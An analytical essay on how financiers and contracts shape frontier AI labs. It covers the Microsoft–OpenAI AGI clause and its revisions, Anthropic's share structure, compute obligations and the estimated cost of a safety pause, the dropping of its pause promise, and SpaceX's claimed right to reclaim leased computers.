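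OpenAI could have responded by suing or by withholding its next model. The earlier test for financiers, which compares the harm that enforcement would prevent with the revenue it would cost, also applies to a lab deciding whether to enforce a rule against its financier. A small trial of a search chatbot was unlikely to cause a disaster, so OpenAI had little to gain by punishing Microsoft and a great deal to lose, since Microsoft was its main investor and ran its computers. Even if OpenAI cared about the rule, it would have been tempted to waive it. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the joint board, after learning of the tests, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

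OpenAI's own directors might have responded more firmly, but Altman failed to tell them about the breach, according to Hagey. By the time they dismissed him, the India test was one of several matters they felt he had kept from them. Business Today (2025) also linked the test to the loss of trust that preceded his dismissal.

The trial gave members of the public access to the model through a Microsoft product, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "downstream deployment." Microsoft could have argued that a limited trial was not a release, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the rule should cover very small tests. But only people who worked for Microsoft or OpenAI were entitled to settle the question, and Microsoft had already begun the trial.

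OpenAI's present Safety and Security Committee has a power to halt releases comparable to the joint board's, and under an agreement with OpenAI, California can go to court if the company takes that power away. No government had a similar agreement protecting the joint board. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the board when they announced their new terms in October 2025 or April 2026, so it is unclear whether the board still reviews anything.

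### The original AGI clause

The AGI clause, by contrast, let OpenAI limit what Microsoft, its largest investor, would receive if the technology became powerful enough. Microsoft's license covered OpenAI's models only up to AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had been reached, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains.

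If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but had no claim on the AGI system. OpenAI could have kept that system to itself, offered it to others or charged Microsoft for a new license. Microsoft had no vote on the declaration, but it gained from every year that passed without one because its existing license covered each new model.

Microsoft had made itself vulnerable to such a decision. At the 2026 trial, Nadella called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door." Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it gave scarce computing power to OpenAI, leaving less for its own AI teams. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP ..." he testified, according to GeekWire, and he wanted to be sure Microsoft could use the results.

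The definition left room to disagree about which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most," and whether a model that does a job well in a test can do it in an office. An OpenAI board could therefore have defended a declaration some years before Microsoft would have accepted it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw the board's power as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights.

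Declaring AGI would also have been dangerous for OpenAI while Microsoft was its only cloud provider, because OpenAI would have cut Microsoft off from its best models but still needed Microsoft's data centers to run them. A threat to declare AGI became more believable after January 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy more of its compute elsewhere.

### A definition based on profit

In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the total owed to its earliest investors under the cap on their returns.

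It is unclear how the $100 billion profit test fitted with the board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune and TechRepublic described that decision as OpenAI's alone until October 2025. But the figure would have given Microsoft a much better basis for challenging an early declaration. If the directors had announced AGI while the company was losing money, Microsoft could have asked them to show where the $100 billion would come from. OpenAI could have answered that the test concerned what its systems were able to earn, but that forecast would have been hard to defend.

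Microsoft stood to lose the same rights as before, but later. OpenAI gave up much of its freedom to declare AGI early, and with it some of its bargaining power. The board could still gain by making a declaration once the company's prospects were good enough.

A profit threshold makes little sense as a safety test. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might earn almost nothing, while a system that handled insurance claims might earn $100 billion without being especially dangerous. A threshold set at the early investors' maximum return protects those investors, and would keep a dangerous system from Microsoft only by coincidence.

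### The expert panel of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement alongside OpenAI's change of corporate form. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts, say who would choose them, or give the definition of AGI they would apply.

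Verification would have ended several of Microsoft's benefits:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through an API (an interface that other programs can call);
- its share of OpenAI's revenue;
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would still keep its most important rights, those to OpenAI's models and products, which now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." It would also keep its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code used to run and adjust the models, because the research rights it stood to lose did not include them. The new terms let Microsoft use the AGI system that the original clause would have denied it.

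The one partial exception was for models meant only for internal use or research. OpenAI counted these as part of its research methods, so after verification it could apparently have withheld such a model from Microsoft by never releasing it.

OpenAI still had good reason to declare AGI as soon as the panel might agree. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of that. Ending the revenue share two years early would have saved it $20 billion. Microsoft had an equally large reason to want the panel to say no. However, a declaration would also have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use for models built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. OpenAI described those limits as far above the level used to train the leading models of the time.

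An independent panel was an improvement on letting an interested party decide alone, but its role was to check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. Under the announced terms, Microsoft could not ask the panel to review a dangerous system that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI. The panel was also not responsible for judging the safety guardrails, and neither company explained what these would consist of or who could object if Microsoft ignored them. This matters because, as in the India test, Microsoft would have held the weights and the guardrails would have depended on its cooperation.

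### The amendment of April 2026

Six months later, on April 27, 2026, the companies published identical announcements of an amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license became non-exclusive. OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress."

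Because of that last phrase, the largest sum that had depended on AGI no longer did. The loss of exclusivity removed two more benefits that a declaration of AGI would have ended. OpenAI (2026) did not mention AGI, the expert panel or the safety guardrails in its own post, and neither did Microsoft.

| Version | Who decides | What Microsoft loses at AGI | What OpenAI gains by declaring AGI | What Microsoft gains if AGI is denied |
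|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Any right to AGI systems | Control of its best systems, and a chance to negotiate new terms | Rights to each new model |
| Profit test, reportedly agreed in 2023 | Apparently still OpenAI's board, using a financial test | The same, but probably later | The same, once it can show enough earning power | The same, with firmer grounds for a dispute |
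| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods, but not the models | An end to revenue payments and freedom to use other clouds | More years of payments and exclusivity |
| April 2026 | Unclear; perhaps still OpenAI and the panel | At most, access to research methods before 2030 | At most, earlier secrecy for its research | At most, research access until 2030 |

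The last row is uncertain because the companies published only summaries of the amended agreement, and terms they left out may still be in force. The panel may still be able to end Microsoft's research rights before 2030, and the limits on Microsoft's own AGI models and the promised guardrails may also have survived. Whatever remains matters far less to either side than the original clause did, because Microsoft's main license and its income from OpenAI no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

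Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again," but it is poor evidence of a new agreement that summer. The change it described, Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, was already in the April amendment. Dellinger's *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (2026) had also traced the looser relationship to April. A further revision would not have been surprising, since April's was at least the third since the start of 2025, by the count in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

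A few months later, OpenAI's leaders began to speak of AGI as something that already existed. At a September 3 briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. This was his own opinion, not a formal declaration by the company. Under the original clause, even that opinion would have alarmed Microsoft, because a vote of OpenAI's board could have followed. By September 2026, such a vote would have changed little between the companies.

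### Safety device or bargaining chip

The clause can be seen as a safety device that protected OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit could hardly ensure that AGI benefited everyone if it had already sold the technology to a single corporation. The clause left the decision to directors who, at least on paper, owed nothing to investors. Microsoft also skipped a safety review to test a search chatbot in India, which gives some reason to keep far more capable systems out of its hands.

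Declaring AGI under the clause would not have obliged OpenAI to test the system, delay its release or show it to a regulator. It would have shifted control from Microsoft and OpenAI to OpenAI alone, which improves safety only if OpenAI is the more cautious of the two. The trigger was also badly suited to safety, because a model can be dangerous long before it can do most jobs, and the board had no duty to declare AGI even when a model reached that point.

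The companies' revisions to the clause strongly suggest that they treated it as a subject for bargaining. In 2023 they reportedly tied the definition of AGI to investors' profits. In October 2025 Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. As part of the same deal, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 they made the payments independent of technical progress and said the change provided "certainty." Each revision settled a question about money or access. The only safety condition either company announced was the undefined guardrails of October 2025.

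The safeguard that OpenAI's directors gave up may have been weak, and may have mattered less to the mission than what they gained, such as compute and a structure that could raise capital. The clause would have been hard to use without a ruinous dispute, and the nonprofit's safety committee has a more direct power to stop a release. But that committee's authority covers OpenAI's conduct, and it is much less clear that the committee could stop Microsoft from misusing a model that Microsoft already has a license to run.

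The clause most plausibly began as a way to protect the nonprofit's mission and became valuable mainly because Microsoft feared it. OpenAI could trade it for better terms because a declaration would have hurt Microsoft so much. The company had already traded most of it away by the time its staff were arguing over how fast the AI race could safely go, a dispute Axios reported in September 2026.

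## Anthropic's investors, its compute contracts and the cost of a pause

Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from being its largest investor and, for years, its only cloud provider. Anthropic, by contrast, buys compute from several suppliers, and the largest of them hold non-voting shares. Its initial public offering on November 19, 2026 raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The prospectus it had to publish beforehand showed who controls the company, what it owes its suppliers and what it must do to receive more of their money. The figures in the prospectus can also be used to roughly estimate what it would cost Anthropic to pause for safety reasons, which it had promised to do under certain conditions until February 2026.

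### Who votes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before shares began trading, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
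| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the choice of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

On most questions, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined, however little of the company they own. But the Trust chooses most of the directors. Its appointees first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay about who could make Anthropic slow down.

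Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thought it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise its trustees are meant to have.

The directors have considerable legal freedom. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive at enormous cost to shareholders and still win in court if it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. The same reasoning would apply to a board that delayed a profitable model. The commenter still doubted that the Trust would be much of a check in practice.

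Amazon and Google have bought nonvoting shares. If a strategic partner sells its nonvoting Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Amazon could therefore sell its shares to someone able to vote them, but the founders would still hold 50.1 percent of the votes.

Separate agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps would not protect Anthropic from an investor that wanted more. They may exist to spare the investors the regulatory or accounting consequences of a larger stake. The caps do have some effect, since Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that should have become shares but would have taken it above 12 percent.

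### Money that arrives in stages

According to Zinner, Amazon added to its earlier $8 billion investment in Anthropic by buying about $5 billion of nonvoting preferred shares under an agreement signed in April 2026, and it promised up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can draw that additional money $5 billion at a time as it meets targets for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements.

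Google bought about $10 billion of the same shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion in further financing, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Zinner reports that this money is subject to conditions concerning certain compute agreements with third parties and to targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google could defer the payment if Anthropic missed a revenue target, though Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. Rijo (2026) gives a different total in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, putting the amount that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion.

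Both arrangements release money as Anthropic meets growth milestones. Neither makes payment conditional on safety testing. If Anthropic took on less capacity while it worked on safeguards, Amazon's money would arrive later. If a delayed model reduced Anthropic's sales, Google's money might also arrive later. A short delay would do limited damage, since three months is only a quarter of the period over which Google measures revenue.

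Anthropic doesn't urgently need this money. On September 30 it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly four times the $35 billion that Amazon and Google have yet to pay, according to Zinner's figures. It has since completed the share sale.

Amazon can also collect its older loans without waiting for Anthropic to pay. When they mature, it can choose to deduct what Anthropic owes from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, a right called set-off.

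Anthropic told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its shareholders, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to a confidential draft prospectus described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive took the White House a report of a jailbreak of an Anthropic model, a way around its safeguards, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Amazon acted on this concern without using its shares or its contracts. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended both models for everyone.

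Amazon's influence is hard to isolate because at least five other companies also went to senior officials within a day. It is also unclear how much safety was at stake. The government's evidence is classified, and Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the public account of the jailbreak, called it "the model working as intended." Still, Amazon, a supplier without a vote, helped trigger an intervention that stopped a product within hours, which none of its disclosed financing rights would have let it do.

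### Payments owed "regardless of actual usage"

Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers minimum payments "regardless of actual usage," and two of those minimums grew before the share sale. Between the draft Reuters saw in September and the amended filing of November 2, Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Amazon's stayed at $110.0 billion.

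If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the provider seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Its lease of SpaceX capacity is much looser, because either side will be able to cancel it on notice from early 2027.

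Anthropic would presumably still owe these payments if it discovered that its next model was too dangerous to train. But a pause would not breach the contracts as long as Anthropic kept paying. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written before the terms were public, warned that a pause could become "a contract problem" with the company's largest financial partners. Under the terms since disclosed, that would happen if Anthropic ran out of money.

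The three minimums are less than a third of what Anthropic has committed to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by the November 10 amendment, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom, which has worked with Google on several generations of Google's AI chips, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to finance part of the rent. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover quarterly rent with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They can also be converted into Anthropic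 shares.

A note carries 9 percent annual interest if Anthropic issues it in normal conditions and 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." Each quarter, the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. After a year, Anthropic would owe about $1.093 billion on a $1 billion note at the lower rate and $1.136 billion at the higher one. If it issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, it would owe about $1.8 billion more after the first year than at the lower rate.

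The name "Breach Period" implies that Anthropic has failed to keep its side of the arrangement. Anthropic warned investors about related defaults, which are failures to pay or perform. These could make much of the lease due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it, KSL reported. Broadcom also holds some of Anthropic's money as security in a restricted account, which Anthropic opened in April and may have to top up.

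Broadcom has less power over the lab's conduct than these terms might suggest, but the terms show that a financier can penalize a breach financially without ending the relationship. A lender worried about safety could do the same by charging 13 percent instead of 9 whenever a lab had missed an outside test. The penalty would be small enough that the lender would actually use it, and a finance director would still notice it.

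Other lenders are further removed from Anthropic. In October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company that will borrow money to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The banks arranging the senior debt will have the first claim on the assets, and Broadcom will support the chips' resale value up to the amount of that debt. With that protection, those lenders have little financial reason to study how Anthropic tests its models, and their main concern is that someone pays to lease the chips.

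### Whether any term concerns safety

The terms described above concern capacity, revenue, ownership and payment, which fits what FTC staff found when they examined earlier partnerships. None of the terms rewards Anthropic for taking a safety measure or requires it to take one.

An undisclosed safety term could still exist. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, and large parts of the commercial agreements are redacted. Rijo lists chip prices, Google's revenue targets, the capacity units behind Amazon's payments and several share-conversion prices among the missing items. Securities rules let a company withhold information only if it is both confidential and immaterial to investors. A clause that let Google cut off $20 billion over a failed safety test would be hard to call immaterial, so it is unlikely to have been redacted, but a duty to send Google the test results might have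 been.

A larger gap is that Rijo's list of the exhibits does not include the main service contracts with the three cloud providers, where a provider would normally set out what customers may do. The list does include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease and a credit agreement.

### The bill for a three-month pause

Sean gives the period each minimum covers, so it is possible to spread the payments evenly and work out an average bill.

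| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 (88 months) | $1.38 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 (120 months) | $0.92 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 (80 months) | $0.56 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | $2.86 billion | $8.6 billion |

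A three-month bill of $8.6 billion is about 6.5 percent of the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, before the share sale. Actual payments will vary and will probably start below the average, because the providers are still building much of the capacity and Anthropic pays as they deliver it.

The table also leaves out Broadcom, SpaceX and everyone else. A better estimate of what Anthropic must pay in three months is $17.7 billion, which is a quarter of the $70.7 billion due over the twelve months and 13 percent of the September cash, though some of it falls under contracts that Anthropic could cancel.

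Anthropic owes both amounts whether or not it pauses, so neither is the cost of a pause. A lab that rented its machines by the hour could save money by stopping training, but the minimums mean Anthropic would keep paying for machines it had switched off. The cost of a pause is whatever those machines would otherwise have earned or produced, which depends on which activity Anthropic stops.

### Pausing training, release or service

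If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling the existing ones, it would lose no revenue at first and might save money. Downing reported that most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and development, so halting the largest training runs would free many chips to serve customers.

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute and $2.0 billion on matching donations. The short-term capacity cost significantly more than comparable machines under its long-term contracts. If Anthropic had been able to move, for example, $2 billion of that work onto chips freed from training, the third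 quarter would have been profitable.

This has practical limits. Chips and networks set up for training may be less efficient at answering customers' requests, and Anthropic would save nothing until the short-term contracts ran out. Research computing also includes small experiments and safety tests, which a sensible pause would leave running. Spare capacity is useful only while customers want it, but the September draft suggests they would, since Anthropic expected growth to be "limited principally by the availability of compute."

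The larger cost of a training pause comes months later, when the next model is late. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, as Kahn and his colleague reported. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. He also reads the prospectus as warning that Anthropic will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which is work that a training pause would stop.

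Holding back a finished model costs money sooner. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third, to $17.0 billion. If a new model would have added the same amount again, and revenue would have stayed flat without it, a three-month delay would cost Anthropic $5.4 billion in sales, about 4 percent of its September cash. The loss could be smaller, because sales of older products might have grown anyway, or much larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

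Withdrawing every model from service would be by far the most expensive choice. Anthropic would lose about $17 billion of revenue in a quarter while still owing about the same amount for compute, on top of staff and other costs. It could survive that on its savings, but businesses that had built Claude into their products would have to find a replacement within days, and many would not come back.

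The cheaper kinds of pause are enough for most dangers that a lab might find in testing before release. If a lab discovers that a new model can help make biological weapons, it can withhold that model and keep selling the old one. It needs to stop service only when the danger is in a model already on sale, and then usually only for that model.

The length of a pause matters as much as its kind. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the bill from October 2027 will average about $29 billion a quarter. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would fall about $12 billion short each quarter before paying its staff. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual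 revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for a few months, but a pause of several years would endanger the company unless it renegotiated its contracts.

The suppliers' own interests also depend on the length of a pause. During a short one, Amazon would still collect its $2.8 billion a quarter, because the minimum protects it, but its shares in Anthropic could lose value. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and a pause lowered that by 5 percent, an investor with 12 percent would lose $9 billion on paper, more than three times the quarter's cloud payments. Amazon's stake has already changed in value by more than that. It booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. An investor in this position has more reason to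 worry about the stock market's reaction to a pause than about empty data centers, but it has no vote to prevent a pause.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, stated in September 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more direct, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

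Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old rule defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each one required. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The rule did not depend on what other companies were doing, although a separate clause allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

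Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic replaced it with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it describes as ambitious but nonbinding, and with regular Risk Reports on its models. It also recast some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that would keep the risk low if every developer adopted them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic is to publish the Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside experts review them.

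The company cited competition as its reason, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The argument is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will build the most advanced models, and the careful company will lose its influence over the others without making the world safer. This argument is serious and would apply even to a lab with no investors, but its weak point is the assumption that nobody would follow. A costly pause by a leading lab might persuade governments or rivals that the danger was real, and a promise to pause cannot do that if the lab abandons it in advance.

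Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took "significant responsibility" for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that people had easily come to believe the company had committed itself irrevocably, or was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that the company was responsible for that impression.

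Critics thought the impression Anthropic had given was what mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had broken its promises and how much it had gained from people relying on them. He noted that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old text had set out very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive." Another critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast.

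Both sides are right about the text, because the old policy contained a firm rule and a right to change it. Knowing about that right should have lowered a reader's trust in the rule, but Anthropic benefited from greater trust. A revisable promise still has some value while it lasts, because the company has to withdraw it in public and explain why, as Anthropic did.

Williams and Freund were more sympathetic than most of the critics. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, they agreed that a lab acting alone faces a real problem, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and preferred an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. They also warned that many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might now copy the retreat.

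Anthropic can still choose to pause. It has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in overseeing the policy. Under version 3.2, the trustees can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers help the trustees learn of dangers, but to halt a training run they would still have to act through the directors they appoint.

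Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in the November 2 amendment that it "may imminently meet" the new policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A finding that it had done so would bring extra safety rules into force. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would respond by stopping alone. On his reading of the prospectus, the company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

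### What connects the change to funders

The argument that investors were behind the change rests mostly on timing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that each time Anthropic weakened the policy, its valuation was higher than the time before, starting from about $4 billion in 2023. An earlier revision in October 2024 replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. Within a week, SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

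This pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion by late May 2026. Any series of changes over that period, including stricter safety rules or a new office, would have coincided with ever higher valuations.

The dates also count against the simplest explanation, that the compute contracts led Anthropic to drop the promise. Anthropic signed its minimum-spend contracts with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April, after it had dropped the promise. The agreement on Broadcom's notes took effect on March 31. Of the large commitments described above, only Microsoft's, from November 2025, came before the change, and if Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, he began before that contract too. Anthropic may still have foreseen its future obligations. Dropping the promise may also have made it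 easier to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, because Anthropic no longer had a rule that might leave the machines idle.

In a subtler version of the argument, no investor had to ask for anything. Anthropic's managers knew that new shareholders expected fast growth, and a rule that might halt growth at an unpredictable moment was awkward to explain to them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* takes this view, arguing that the promise to stop was incompatible with the promise to grow. This is plausible, but Kaplan's explanation predicts the same behavior. A lab will drop a promise to pause alone whether it fears losing to competitors or disappointing its investors, and most labs fear both, since investors mainly want a stake in whichever lab wins.

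Better evidence would separate the two, such as a message from an investor objecting to the promise, a draft contract that made its removal a condition, or testimony from a director that the board had discussed funders' reactions. The lawsuit over OpenAI brought out material of that kind, but nothing similar has emerged about Anthropic's policy. The change is therefore consistent with Hermle and Leicht's prediction about funders but does little to confirm it. In the same month, Anthropic kept refusing to lift its limits on military use, at a real cost, which is a reason to doubt that it drops every promise that threatens its revenue.

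The evidence that funders did not defend the pause promise is firmer. Google and Amazon together agreed to invest another $15 billion within about two months of its removal, and in May investors supplied $65 billion more. SaferAI's low grades had been public throughout. Any of these investors could have made restoring the pause rule a condition of investing. If any did, they failed to get it restored and invested anyway.

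## SpaceX's claimed right to take back Anthropic's computers

None of the terms Anthropic has disclosed with its cloud providers and lenders concerns safety, but one supplier, SpaceX, has said publicly that it might cut Anthropic off if Anthropic's AI does harm. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that makes the Grok chatbot. Soon after the announcement, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity."

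### Whether the right exists

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Musk's posts. Musk said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by what they did to make Claude good for humanity. He compared the lease to SpaceX launching competitors' satellites. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

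*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. The companies' later filings don't support Musk's claim. SpaceX's May prospectus described the lease in a short passage, quoted by Willison (2026), that covers price, duration and notice. Anthropic's October filing covers the same subjects, and neither passage mentions harm.

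A harm clause could still exist, because the contract is not public. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to file the agreements because they were ordinary business, and Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing includes no SpaceX contract. But Musk's later posts make a separate clause less likely. In late May he said SpaceX had asked for a short lease because "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back," as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He did not mention harm. The right he had claimed three weeks earlier may have been only SpaceX's ordinary right to end the contract on notice.

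### The terms of the lease

The companies have described the lease differently at different times, partly because they kept changing it.

| Account | Monthly rent at full capacity | Most that Anthropic would pay | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, May 20 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion, through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | Not stated | Not stated | After 180 days, on 90 days' notice |
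| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | $1.25 billion | About $44 billion to $46 billion | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's filing, October 26 | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Musk's 180 days roughly match the June prospectus if they include the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. But he described the notice as coming after the 180 days, which would make the total about nine months. The difference mattered to people buying SpaceX's shares. The Next Web calculated that a six-month lease was worth at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

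By October the lease was much larger and harder to leave. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the monthly rent had risen to about two and a half times the June figure. There are now at least two agreements, each with its own fixed period. If either company gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement will end in April or May 2027 and the second around June.

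### What a harm clause would add

Suppose that in mid-December 2026 SpaceX became convinced that a Claude model was helping people attack hospitals. Without a harm clause, it would have to wait for the fixed periods to end and then give 90 days' notice, so it would not get the last of its computers back for about six months. A harm clause would let it act at once. Until early 2027, such a clause would therefore give SpaceX a power that the published terms do not.

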